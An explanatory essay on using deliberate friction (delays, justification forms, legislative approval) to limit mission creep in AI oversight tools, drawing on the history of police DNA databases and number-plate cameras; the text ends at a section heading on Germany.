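# Deliberate friction as a safeguard against mission creep in AI oversight tools

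## What mission creep and deliberate friction are

Mission creep is the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, the people it originally covered, or its original users. For example, a police force might set up a database to solve murders and some years later let housing officials search it for benefit fraud. AI oversight tools, which governments and companies use to monitor, license or shut down AI systems and the computers they run on, can expand in the same way. One possible safeguard is deliberate friction, which is effort, delay, cost or the need for a second party's consent that designers add to a system to discourage some of its uses. Friction may keep an oversight tool within its scope, but it can also hinder the people who use the tool properly.

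A monitoring tool might be software that records which data-centre customers run very large AI training jobs and reports them to a regulator. A licensing tool might be a rule that a company needs a permit before it trains a model above a certain size. A shutdown tool might be a remote switch that lets authorised officials stop the chips in a data centre. Each could be put to other uses. Tax inspectors might want the customer records, a permit board could start to favour firms that please the government of the day, and officials could use the shutdown switch in a trade dispute. These cases are hypothetical, and the documented ones come mostly from older systems: police DNA databases, number-plate cameras and telephone interception.

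### Creep and ordinary change

Academic writers mostly call the phenomenon function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year use the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so a faster search of the same records for the same reasons is not function creep. The change is transformative because it is a change in kind, although it looks like more of the same.

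But systems acquire new functions all the time, and people often welcome them. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Koops gave two conditions that distinguish creep from innovation. The new function causes concern in itself, and nobody has properly acknowledged that the change is transformative and needs discussion. On this account, an agency that openly proposes a new use, argues for it and wins the argument has not engaged in creep, even if its opponents still call it that. Everyday usage is looser and covers openly debated extensions too. The narrower sense is more useful to a designer because it identifies changes that went through without anyone having to decide on them, a fault that design might repair.

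*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay by Kornweitz for the AI Now Institute, argues that designers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so creep is how such systems normally operate rather than a fault. The essay's main case is a partnership between the World Food Programme and Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence services. The programme's local partners enter aid recipients' biometric data into a database. When the programme announced that Palantir would help with logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. No data-processing function had changed, but the possibility of a new use had put people at risk.

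Koops's definition excludes that case because it requires a change in what the system does. Kornweitz goes further, arguing that the belief in control by design is itself what enables creep. The Syrian case supports only a narrower claim, that a technical limit on a system does little for people who have no reason to trust the limit. If Kornweitz's claim were always true, deliberate friction would be harmful because it would give false comfort. The essay is a stronger challenge to purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not serve another. Under European data protection law, the rule bars only new purposes that are incompatible with the original one, it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and agencies with broad security mandates can override the rule anyway.

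### Inconvenience on purpose

*Desirable Inefficiency*, by the law professor Ohm and the computer scientist Frankle, collects cases in which engineers deliberately wasted time, which they usually treat as a defect. Its main example is IEX, an American stock exchange that delays all its trading messages by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a container the size of a shoebox. The delay is meant to prevent front-running. When a broker splits a large order among several exchanges, a high-speed trader can spot the first piece, reach the other exchanges before the remaining pieces do, and profit as the rest of the order pushes up the price. With the coil in place, news of a trade at IEX gets out too late for anyone to get ahead of the rest of the order.

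Ohm and Frankle define such a system by two problems. It spends more time, energy or space than necessary on a basic problem, here exchanging messages with traders, in order to solve a related "enhanced" problem, here excluding unfair trading. The criteria for success on the enhanced problem must involve human judgement or values. This condition rules out plain trade-offs. A large car that burns more fuel to carry more luggage, for example, only trades one kind of efficiency for another. A searchable register of AI training runs would fit the definition well. The basic problem is to return the record that the user looked up, the enhanced one is to return it only for reasons within the register's purpose, and somebody has to judge which reasons qualify.

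Ohm and Frankle compare friction to a dial because it can be adjusted by degrees, while a ban is either on or off. They imagine a regulator who makes a face-recognition service respond as slowly as if its server were on Mars. The regulator can later lengthen the delay to eight hours by moving the imaginary server to Neptune, or shorten it to 1.3 seconds by moving it to the Moon. Friction suits uses that are only sometimes justified, but it is the wrong safeguard against uses that never are, because anyone willing to put up with the delay can go ahead.

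Deliberate friction also differs from accidental friction. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, point out that a branch blown onto the road by a storm may slow traffic just as a speed bump does. But nobody chose to put the branch there, and the road crew will clear it away. Similarly, an old database that takes ten minutes to return results may well discourage idle searches, but the technician who speeds it up will not know that the slowness was protecting anyone. A deliberate delay at least has a stated reason, which anyone who wants to remove it can be required to address.

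On this view, friction is a means and never an end. Frischmann and Benesch offer six headings for comparing measures: the type of friction, its direct effect on the people who meet it, how the design produces it, its purpose, the conditions under which it applies, and who governs it. They report that speed bumps work, citing research in many countries that found lower speeds and fewer pedestrian injuries and deaths. But speed bumps also slow ambulances. A shutdown tool is in much the same position as an ambulance, because the use that justifies it is urgent.

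Frischmann and Benesch, crediting the legal scholar Mark Lemley, distinguish friction that enforces a prohibition from friction that only prompts reflection. A sobriety checkpoint stops every driver to enforce a prohibition on some of them, whereas a notice-and-consent screen delays people so that they reflect, then lets them do as they like. Oversight tools can use either kind. If a user must type a reason for a search but nobody reads it, the measure works only by delay and reflection. If a supervisor reads the reason and can refuse the search, the measure works like the checkpoint, and its strength depends on how often the supervisor refuses.

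### A limit that nobody wrote down

Accidental friction can protect people for a long time before anyone notices it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered the use of a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance took a large team, so it was rare. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) provides some.

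They estimate that an hour of an FBI agent's time costs about $50, including benefits. Following a car through city streets unnoticed takes five agents in five cars, which costs $275 an hour with running costs. A radio beeper on the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, plus a $40 monthly subscription. With the phone company's help, the police can track a suspect without leaving the office.

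| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | $1.19 |
| GPS device on the car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani acknowledge that their estimates are rough. They leave out the cost of equipment and the time spent reading the results, and the phone companies' prices date from 2009. These flaws hardly matter when tracking someone with five cars costs an estimated 770 times as much as using a GPS device. When the court ruled, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. At five agents per target, the same surveillance would have occupied 15,000 agents, and the bureau had 13,785. That figure assumes agents work around the clock. At the 50-hour week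 used in the salary estimate, the job would have taken about 50,000. Mass tracking had been impractical because it required paying so many agents, so nobody had needed to pass a law against it.

The legal scholar Harry Surden calls a barrier of this kind a structural right because it makes some conduct so difficult or expensive that people have much the same protection as a legal right would give them, until technology removes the barrier. He advises lawmakers to replace the lost practical barriers with legal ones. Bankston and Soltani turn this into a rule of thumb for courts. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, its use invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, and constitutional limits on searches should apply. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their figures also cover only prices, not how many more people the police followed once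 following was cheap, although the 3,000 devices give some idea.

Anyone who automates an existing form of oversight faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose inspectors visit data centres in person and can manage forty visits a year. Software that inspects every data centre each night removes a limit on what they can look into, one that isn't written in any statute or manual. Before the switch, the software's designers would do well to write down what the expense of in-person visits now prevents.

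### What a higher cost does

A simple model shows what to expect when a designer restores some of the time that a search used to take. The model defines the value of a search as the number of minutes the user would be willing to spend on it, and assumes that the user runs the search whenever its value exceeds the number of minutes it takes. Out of N possible searches, the number run is then N multiplied by the share whose value exceeds the time required. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

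The same added work can deter a modest share of searches or nearly all of them, depending on how much the searches are worth to users. Suppose there are 1,000 possible searches, and a new requirement, such as a written justification, raises the time each takes from 1 minute to 20. Each search's value is the most time a user would spend on it. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, the number of searches falls from 990 to 800. If they instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, most searches are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The share worth more than c minutes is then e^(−c/5), and the number of searches falls from about 819 to 18.

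So the effect of friction depends on how the values are spread. Increasing the friction from one minute to two loses about 1 per cent of the searches in the even case and 18 per cent in the exponential case. The designer seldom knows the spread in advance, so a short trial would help.

A trial of that kind measures how many searches are lost but not which ones. A more serious difficulty is that friction removes the searches users value least, which may not be the harmful ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 possible searches are proper and 100 are improper, with exponentially distributed values in both groups. If the proper searches are routine checks with a mean value of 5 minutes and the improper ones are personal vendettas with a mean value of 30, the added friction cuts proper searches from 737 to 16 and improper ones from 97 to 51. The improper share of searches rises from about an eighth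 to about three quarters. If instead the improper searches come from idle curiosity, with a mean value of 2 minutes, and the proper ones have a mean value of 30, the same friction eliminates the improper searches and leaves 462 of the 870 proper ones. Friction is therefore good at stopping idle curiosity but weak against users with a strong motive, and it may leave the system with a worse mix of uses than before.

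By contrast, *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. In the model, a cap of 800 yields 800 searches under either distribution, so the designer doesn't have to guess the values. Someone still has to choose which 800 go ahead.

Friction can also vary from one use to the next. The iPhone's passcode lock, another of Ohm and Frankle's examples, imposed no delay for the first four wrong guesses, then one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. Nine wrong guesses meant 96 minutes of waiting, nearly all of it for people who did not know the code. A delay that grows with repeated use separates users by how much they do, regardless of how much they value doing it. An oversight tool designed this way would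 add little friction to a single look-up and much more to a bulk search.

The model overstates how well friction works in some respects. It assumes that the user personally feels the burden, but an officer on a salary may not much mind twenty minutes of paperwork. It also assumes that the paperwork will keep taking twenty minutes, but a language model that drafts the justifications would bring that back to one. Finally, it counts every search that does not take place as prevented, although the user may have obtained the information elsewhere, for example by buying it. Such displacement makes friction look more effective in the system's own records than it is.

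### Per-use friction and scope friction

The written justification is per-use friction, because users meet it each time they use the system. Scope friction arises only when someone tries to change what the system is for, as when a new purpose needs a new law. The two guard against different problems. Requiring legislation doesn't stop a clerk from looking up a neighbour, because the clerk isn't changing the register's official purpose. Requiring written justifications doesn't stop an agency that has lawfully obtained a new purpose, because it can fill in the forms.

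The economics also differ, because people who want a new purpose go through the approval process once and then benefit for years. Suppose the new purpose would bring 1,000 searches a year, and each search would save the agency 30 minutes but take 20 minutes to carry out. The agency would gain 10 minutes per search, or about 167 hours a year. If the approval process takes 500 hours of officials' time, the agency recovers that time in three years. With ten times as many searches, it does so in less than four months. Scope friction that only adds work will therefore fail first in the largest and most useful systems, where creep would do the most harm.

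The stronger argument for requiring a new law is that it forces a decision. A legislature can refuse, unlike a form, and even if it agrees, it has had to acknowledge the change, so Koops's condition about missing discussion no longer holds. But if users stretch the purpose slightly with each search, nobody ever proposes a new purpose, and the requirement never applies. Someone can detect this drift only by reading the records of individual uses.

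The IEX coil combines both kinds. It delays every order, and the exchange cannot remove the delay by changing software. Ohm and Frankle note that a few lines of code could have produced the same 350 microseconds for much less money. But software is easy to alter and a bypass in it is easy to hide, while an experienced outsider could trace the cable in a few hours. This is in tension with their praise of friction as a dial, because friction that is easy to adjust is also easy to reduce. For example, staff might complain about a search form and a manager might shorten it, until a year later it has a single box that everyone fills with the same word. A driver who dislikes a speed bump cannot remove it, but an agency that finds its own search form tedious usually can, unless the designer has given that decision to someone else.

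## Forecasting how a system will spread: DNA databases

Designers can add friction only to changes that someone has foreseen. Police DNA databases are a good guide to which changes to expect, because governments have run them since the 1990s, changed their rules many times and published counts of the people in them. These systems start with a sample of biological material, usually cells from inside the cheek, which contains a person's whole genome. A laboratory then derives a short code, called a profile, from the sample. A current British profile has 16 pairs of numbers and a sex marker, according to *Supplementary content* (2026), from the FIND Strategy Board, which governs the national database.

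### Listing the routes

One way to forecast how a planned system will spread is to describe it in one sentence and then vary each part. For the UK's National DNA Database in 1995, that sentence would have been roughly: "Police may indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of people convicted of or cautioned for a recordable offence (broadly, one that can lead to prison) and compare them with profiles from crime scenes, but must destroy everyone else's profiles when the case ends."

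The database's purpose could widen from solving crimes to identifying bodies. It could cover more people, such as those arrested but never charged. New users, including foreign police forces, could gain access. Somebody could link the profiles to other data, lengthen the retention period, or remove a safeguard such as the duty to destroy samples. For each change, the designer asks who would gain, how much money and effort they would need, and who would have to agree. A change is likely if a powerful user gains a lot from it, the data already exist, and a manager can approve it alone. The exercise also produces false alarms, but these do the designer little harm. For example, a list written in 1995 would probably have included access for insurers, which Parliament never granted.

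Some changes are easy to miss because they leave the rules on a system's purpose and coverage untouched. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi (2022) used Swedish legislative papers from 1945 to 2013 to show how surveillance powers grew in Sweden. He distinguishes three kinds of growth: surveillance can cover more people and subjects, reveal more about each person, or operate under weaker safeguards. He argues that debates about creep mostly concern the number of people, so the other two kinds get too little attention.

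Depth grows when a technology's affordances (what it allows its users to do) change. Telephone metadata in the 1960s was a list of numbers dialled from a landline, but today it includes the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone. Yet Swedish legislators kept treating metadata as much less sensitive than the content of calls, and reused the same analysis almost word for word for decades. Laboratories can likewise learn far more from a DNA swab today than they could when police took it in 1996.

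Naarttijärvi uses the term "safeguard rollback" for cases where the aim of a power stays the same but the protections around it weaken. When Sweden let its signals intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables in 2008, public anger forced the government to bar the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 both gained that right, but in exchange they could no longer receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. By 2019 that limit had gone too, because it would have cut off reports about a suspected terrorist plot just when the plot became serious enough to investigate.

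The complaint was reasonable, and someone could have predicted it in 2013. Designers can therefore test each safeguard by writing down the complaint a conscientious user will make about it after a year and deciding in advance how to answer it. If there's no good answer, the safeguard probably won't last, and the designer should look for one that interferes less with proper use.

### Britain: from the convicted to the arrested

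The British DNA database began with a fairly strict rule but lost it within a decade. *Was this an ending?* (Skinner and Wienroth, 2019) lists the main laws and the number of records a few years after each.

| Law | What it allowed | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 | Indefinite retention of profiles after a conviction or caution | 1,611,445 (March 2002) |
| Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 | Indefinite retention of samples and profiles after a charge, even if a court cleared the person; no withdrawal of consent by volunteers | 2,099,964 (March 2003) |
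| Criminal Justice Act 2003 | Sampling and retention after any arrest for a recordable offence, from the age of ten | 3,085,766 (March 2005) |
| Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 | Identification of dead people and body parts | 4,428,376 (March 2007) |

Two counter-terrorism Acts, in 2000 and 2001, added terrorism suspects. The Blair government, which wanted profiles of "virtually the entire active criminal population", also funded the database's growth through a DNA Expansion Programme. The database grew from about 737,000 people's profiles in 2000 to 5.6 million in 2008, and by 2009 it held records equivalent to about a tenth of the population of England and Wales. The 2001 Act opened three of the six routes, since it covered more people, kept their records for longer and removed volunteers' right to withdraw consent.

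The reversal came from the European Court of Human Rights rather than Parliament. In 2001, police in Sheffield arrested two people, identified in the case as S. and Michael Marper, and kept their DNA although neither was convicted. British courts sided with the police. In December 2008, the European court's *Grand Chamber Judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) found unanimously that keeping the DNA violated the right to respect for private life. The court objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* recounts that the court was also troubled by the stigma of treating people who were entitled to the presumption of innocence in the same way as convicts.

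Compliance took almost five years. The Labour government first proposed keeping unconvicted people's profiles for six years, and in some cases twelve. The coalition that took office in 2010 preferred the Scottish rule, under which the police mostly kept DNA only from people convicted of offences. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 applied a version of this rule to England and Wales, with exceptions that include three years' retention for some people charged with serious offences. It also required every sample to be destroyed once a laboratory had derived a profile from it, with narrow exceptions.

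In October 2013 the Home Office minister James Brokenshire (2013), in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*, told Parliament that officials had deleted 1,766,000 profiles of innocent people, 480,000 of them taken from children, and had destroyed 7,753,000 samples. But the Act did not change the power to sample people on arrest, and the database soon began to grow again. It held nearly 6.2 million profiles of individuals in March 2018, according to Statewatch's *UK: Expansion of the national DNA database accelerates*, and 7,404,888 in March 2025, according to the FIND Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board Annual Report April 2024 – March 2025* (2025). About 17 per cent of the 2025 profiles are duplicates, so the database covers some 6.15 million people, more than at the time of the ruling.

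The other routes opened too, but more slowly. British police now exchange DNA data with 27 European countries. They can also run familial searches, which look for close relatives of an unknown offender whose own profile is not in the database. A convicted man's profile can therefore lead police to his brother, who was never sampled, which was not an obvious use of a collection that began as a record of offenders. The chair of the board, or a nominee, must approve each familial search, and there were 39 in 2024–25. Two newer databases, which the board keeps apart from the main one, hold the profiles of missing people and of people at risk of harm, such as possible victims of forced marriage. The searches the board routinely runs on a vulnerable person's profile depend on which version of the consent form that person signed, so a change of policy doesn't automatically apply to people who signed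 a narrower version.

### The United States: a power waiting to be used

According to *DNA Databanking*, a Congressional Research Service report, early DNA database laws in the United States covered crimes, such as sex offences, that had high rates of reoffending and for which police were likely to find biological evidence. Later laws added more offences and then people under arrest. The Justice for All Act of 2004 extended federal collection to everyone convicted of a felony, according to a Department of Justice notice (2008). The DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005 then added people under arrest and foreigners in federal detention.

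American courts resisted the expansion of DNA collection less than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg did. The Congressional Research Service's *Compulsory DNA Collection* describes how they had generally upheld collection from convicted people but by 2010 had reached differing results about arrestees. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court settled the dispute over arrestees by allowing police to take DNA without a warrant from people arrested for serious crimes. The court relied heavily on the argument that DNA, like fingerprints, is used to identify the person in custody.

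For years the government made little use of its power to collect DNA from immigration detainees. The Obama administration relied on a regulation that excused collection where it was not feasible, according to *DNA Collection in Immigration Custody and the Threat of Genetic Surveillance*, an article in the *California Law Review*. In March 2020 the Justice Department removed the Department of Homeland Security's authority to grant that broad exemption, and detainees' profiles began entering CODIS, the FBI's national DNA system, in large numbers. The change did not require a vote in Congress, which had granted the power fifteen years earlier.

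Growth since then has been far greater than any in the British figures. Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024), with statistics updated in August 2026, counts 23,212 profiles in the detainee index in August 2016 and 3,345,692 in December 2025. Almost a million were added in 2025. Police across the country search crime-scene evidence against the larger "offender" index, which includes these profiles. Detainees' share of that index has risen from about 0.2 per cent to more than 17 per cent, although immigration detention often involves no criminal accusation.

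Practical obstacles had held the numbers down for a while. Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2022 border officers took DNA from only about 634,000 of the nearly 1.7 million people they encountered, partly because they ran out of collection kits. By the end of fiscal 2024, the FBI's laboratory had a backlog of 1.8 million samples. The bureau has asked for 45 more posts and $23.4 million, and accidental friction of this sort usually disappears through such requests.

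Officers have also gone beyond their own rules on whom to sample. According to Homeland Security documents, routine collection applied to people aged 14 to 79, yet between January 2025 and January 2026 border officers sent the FBI profiles of 492 children under 14. Georgetown Law's *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025) found that the department had taken DNA from about 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024, in some cases without recording a reason. Georgetown's lawyers argue that no federal law permits the department to take a citizen's DNA unless that person has been arrested, charged or convicted. Four people whom agents detained at a protest near Chicago have sued because agents took their DNA, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case (CBS News, *Chicago DNA lawsuit used as case study in new "genetic surveillance" report*, 2026).

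The programme's stated purpose has also shifted. Officials long described it as a way to identify detainees, the same argument that persuaded the Supreme Court. But in March 2025 a lawyer at the immigration enforcement agency wrote in an internal message that the programme's "primary purpose" was to build a national database for solving crimes. The prosecution of Ronald Genao-Díaz fits that purpose better than it fits identification. Taman Mohamed (2026) writes in *He Was Leaving the U.S. CBP Demanded His DNA Anyway* that border officers had already confirmed who he was from his fingerprints, passport and national identity card, and that the government prosecuted him for refusing to give a sample.

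### Data that the police did not collect

The designers of both national databases knew that the police would use them, but the people who built genealogy sites and hospital screening programmes had no such warning. In 2018, Californian investigators found the Golden State Killer through his distant cousins on GEDmatch, a website where people upload consumer DNA test results to look for relatives. The site's terms then limited police to cases of murder and sexual assault. Its owners made an exception for an assault in Utah, users objected, and in May 2019 GEDmatch excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in.

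The searchable pool fell from more than a million people to nearly none overnight. That November, *The New York Times* reported that about 185,000 of the site's 1.3 million users had opted in. It also reported that a Florida judge had granted a detective a warrant to search the whole database, including the profiles of people who had not opted in, and that GEDmatch had complied. So the default greatly reduced routine searching but did not protect against a court order. It also could not protect people whose relatives opted in, because one cousin's profile exposes the whole family.

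A 2021 Maryland law limits police searches of consumer DNA databases. Investigators need a judge's approval, must normally try the criminal DNA database first, and may search only for serious crimes, chiefly murder, rape and other grave sexual offences. They may use only sites that have told users about police searches and asked for their consent. The law is about as thorough as any of its kind, but it binds only investigations in Maryland, so detectives elsewhere can still find a Maryland resident through a cousin's profile.

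Police in New Jersey obtained DNA from a public health programme. Hospitals prick the heel of nearly every newborn and send the blood to a state laboratory, which tests for rare diseases. According to a lawsuit that the state's public defender brought in 2022, police investigating a 1996 sexual assault used a subpoena to get a blood spot taken from a baby about nine years earlier, and the baby's DNA led them to the father. They did not need a warrant. The laboratory could hand over the spot because it kept spots for up to 23 years, long after the medical tests were finished. Nobody had planned a police database, but a large store of identifiable blood, kept for that long, could be used as one. In 2024 the health department cut the retention period to two years for most babies.

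### What the police gain

The main argument for large DNA databases is that they help solve serious crimes. The FIND Strategy Board reports that in 2024–25, 65.7 per cent of crime-scene profiles matched a person when laboratories loaded them into the British database. Routine searches produced 20,410 matches between crime scenes and people, including 529 in rape cases and 460 in cases of murder, attempted murder or manslaughter. Those 460 matches equalled 26 per cent of the number of such crimes that police recorded that year. In one case, a fingerprint and DNA on a sword hidden in a tree identified a boy who was still denying killing a 16-year-old.

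DNA matches amounted to only 0.3 per cent of recorded offences, partly because frauds and most thefts leave no DNA to find. In a pilot study of a few police forces, only 28.3 per cent of matches led to a detection, while 53.1 per cent ended with insufficient evidence and 12.1 per cent came from people who had a legitimate reason to be at the scene. If those forces are typical, routine matches led to about 5,800 detections among nearly 7 million recorded crimes. The Home Office's 2009 consultation paper reported over 390,000 crimes with DNA matches in ten and a half years, but that figure does not show how many led to a detection.

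Deciding whether a database should grow requires knowing how many more crimes police would solve by adding a particular group of people, which none of these figures measures. NORC's *Using DNA to Improve Public Safety* argues that the same evidence yields more leads as the number of profiles rises, and cites American and Danish studies in which people subject to DNA collection were less likely to be convicted of new crimes. This is a serious argument for sampling at arrest or conviction, and the studies conflict with Skinner and Wienroth's 2019 remark that there was no evidence of deterrence. The argument is much less relevant to asylum seekers or children, and it doesn't show that police must keep the profiles of people a court has cleared. In 2007, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found little evidence that keeping such profiles helped much with detection.

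The 2012 Act keeps part of the benefit. Police still compare every arrested person's profile with the unmatched crime-scene profiles in the database, of which there were 220,535 in March 2025, and delete it afterwards if the law requires. Once they delete a profile, they can't use it to catch someone who was cleared this year and commits a burglary next year. Yvette Cooper, then the opposition's spokeswoman on home affairs, thought that loss was too great. Without a count of such cases, it is hard to say whether she was right.

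### How much a new statute slows things down

Requiring an Act of Parliament is weaker scope friction than it sounds. Parliament passed five Acts that widened the British database between 2000 and 2005, and passed the one that reduced it only after an international court had ruled against the government. Congress widened the US federal categories twice in quick succession, and the largest expansion, the sampling of immigration detainees, needed no new statute.

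Legislators also did not always consider what they were creating when they voted. Diane Abbott, a Labour MP, complained in 2009 that the database had "emerged sideways and incrementally", although Parliament had approved every main step. Each bill dealt with one more group of people, without addressing whether the country wanted a tenth of its population on file. A legislature can therefore approve every change and still produce creep in Koops's sense.

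Sweden offers the best evidence on the other side. A 1973 law allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom the state wanted to deport as terrorists but could not, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, one committee called further exceptions "out of the question", and another also refused to widen the power. The limit lasted 34 years, until 2007, when the government extended preventive surveillance well beyond deportees and cited the old law as proof that this was nothing new. Ministers in all three countries may also have dropped other plans because they didn't want to defend a bill, and a count of laws passed would miss those.

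A statutory requirement seems to work best when it stops officials from using a route that gets less scrutiny. In 2009 the Labour government wanted to set the new British retention rules by ministerial order. Two parliamentary committees objected that the matter was too important for that, and the government had to put its plan in a bill. In the American case, officials didn't need new legislation because Congress had already granted them a broad power and let them decide when to use it. Any forecast should include unused powers of this kind, since the approval that should have slowed their use has already been given.

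### Which limits held

Destroying the physical samples has been the most lasting safeguard. Even if a later government repeals the 2012 Act, it cannot test samples that no longer exist. Destruction also saved money. The Home Office estimated that storing a sample cost 90 pence a year and destroying it cost 3 pence, so keeping the 7.75 million samples would have cost about £7 million a year. The biometrics commissioner, the official who oversees the rules, admitted that he could not check compliance systematically. He still thought deliberate breaches unlikely, because neither police forces nor laboratories had a commercial reason to keep paying for freezers. In the United States, the FBI keeps the samples, so it could later extract more information from them.

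The limit on how many markers are stored has held up less well. Older British profiles used 10 pairs of numbers and newer ones use 16, and the board is working on adding more markers, including some on the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers. Even the short profiles turned out to be enough to find relatives. But limiting markers and destroying samples support each other, because once a laboratory has destroyed a sample, it cannot add new markers to the old profile without swabbing the person again.

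Lists of qualifying offences were the least effective safeguard. Both countries started with a short, reasoned list, and both later extended collection to people who had been arrested. Such lists are easy to lengthen because there is always another crime that seems as bad as the last one added. Court orders proved unpredictable. One court forced the biggest deletion in the history of these databases, and another opened GEDmatch to a detective against its users' wishes. Requiring a judge's approval guards against idle or unexplained searches, but police will often get their order if the data exist and the crime is grave. The designer of any register should assume that whatever it stores can one day be produced in court.

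### A checklist for a new system

These questions apply to an AI oversight tool as much as to a DNA database. The designer should answer them in writing before building anything.

1. **New purposes.** What else could these data do tomorrow, with no new equipment? Which of those uses are forbidden, and who would have to agree to allow one?
2. **More people.** What reason justifies covering the first group, and does the same reason apply to the next group along? If it does, that group will probably follow.
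3. **More users.** Who could demand access from outside, for example with a subpoena or a warrant, and what would they get?
4. **Links.** Which other datasets would make these records more revealing, and does anyone need permission to connect them?
5. **Longer retention.** When does the original task end, and what gets destroyed that day? Does keeping the data cost the holder more than deleting them?
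6. **Removal of safeguards.** What will an honest user complain about after a year, and what is the answer?
7. **Unused powers.** What does the law already permit that nobody is doing yet, and who could start it without a vote?
8. **Changed technology.** What could a better method extract from the same records in ten years? On what date will somebody go through this list again?

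## Limiting what is kept and shared: number-plate cameras

Number-plate cameras can serve much of their purpose while keeping almost no records, unlike DNA databases, which have to keep theirs for years. They are therefore a good test of two simple limits on mission creep, deleting records early and restricting who can search them. Legislatures, courts and suppliers have set these limits at very different levels, and journalists and auditors have found out how well some of them worked.

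### From image to alert or search

A number-plate camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the plate into text. The system also records the place, date, time and often the direction of travel. According to the Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), American cameras originally recorded only plate numbers but can now also identify vehicles by make, model and colour. A detective without a plate number can therefore search for every white van that passed a burgled house.

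The system can immediately check each plate against a hotlist, a list of plates the police are looking for, and alert an officer to a match. It can also store the record for later searches. Records of plates that don't match are no longer needed for alerts after a few seconds, but later searches require keeping everyone's records because the police don't know in advance which car a detective will ask about.

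New uses of number-plate cameras come mostly from the stored records. A hotlist alert gives police a wanted car's current location, whereas a month of stored sightings can show where its driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Finding this out takes no new cameras or software, and the search is the same whether the user is a murder detective, an immigration officer or a jealous husband with a police login.

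### The arithmetic of retention

The number of records a camera holds is the number of plates it reads each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps each record. The table shows this total for a camera that reads 10,000 plates a day, and how many times a commuter who passes it twice a day would appear in its records.

| Retention period | Records held | Sightings of the commuter |
|---|---|---|
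| 3 minutes | about 21 | usually none |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 14 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 60 |
| 1 year | 3,650,000 | 730 |

New Hampshire has the shortest period. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police must destroy each record within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted-person broadcast. Three minutes is 1/480 of a day, which gives an average of 20.8 records. The state's definition, in the General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* (2016), covers only readers that an officer operates from a vehicle, so the table's first row, which assumes a fixed camera, is hypothetical.

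Shortening the retention period seems to hurt investigators mainly when the period is already short. Flock Safety, an American supplier with more than 120,000 cameras, cut its default from 30 days to seven in August 2026. Its chief executive wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that over 90 per cent of searches made without a full plate take place within a week. If so, a customer that adopts the new default deletes 77 per cent of its records and loses fewer than a tenth of those searches. The figure doesn't cover searches for a known plate, which officers would use to follow a particular person.

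A retention period limits only how far back a single search can reach. Seven days of records are enough to learn a commuter's routine, and an officer who runs the same search every week and saves the results will have a year of movements after 52 searches. But an auditor can spot 52 repeated searches more easily than one.

### Long retention in Britain

Britain relies on rules about access rather than early deletion. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days after dozens of police* cites a Home Office assessment that the national system has around 12,700 cameras and collects roughly 60 million reads a day. Police keep these reads for 12 months, or about 22 billion records. Under New Hampshire's rule, the same network would hold about 125,000. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 and national policing standards govern who may use the records.

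By 2010, police in Birmingham had put up about 200 cameras, many of them plate readers, around two largely Muslim neighbourhoods under a scheme called Project Champion. A counter-terrorism fund paid for them, but officials had presented the scheme to residents mainly as a measure against ordinary crime and antisocial behaviour. After protests, the police covered the cameras with plastic bags and later removed them without ever switching them on. Retention and access were not the main problem, because the scheme had a second purpose before it had any data. A limit on expanding the scheme beyond its stated purpose would therefore have come too late.

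### Germany and the plates that do not match

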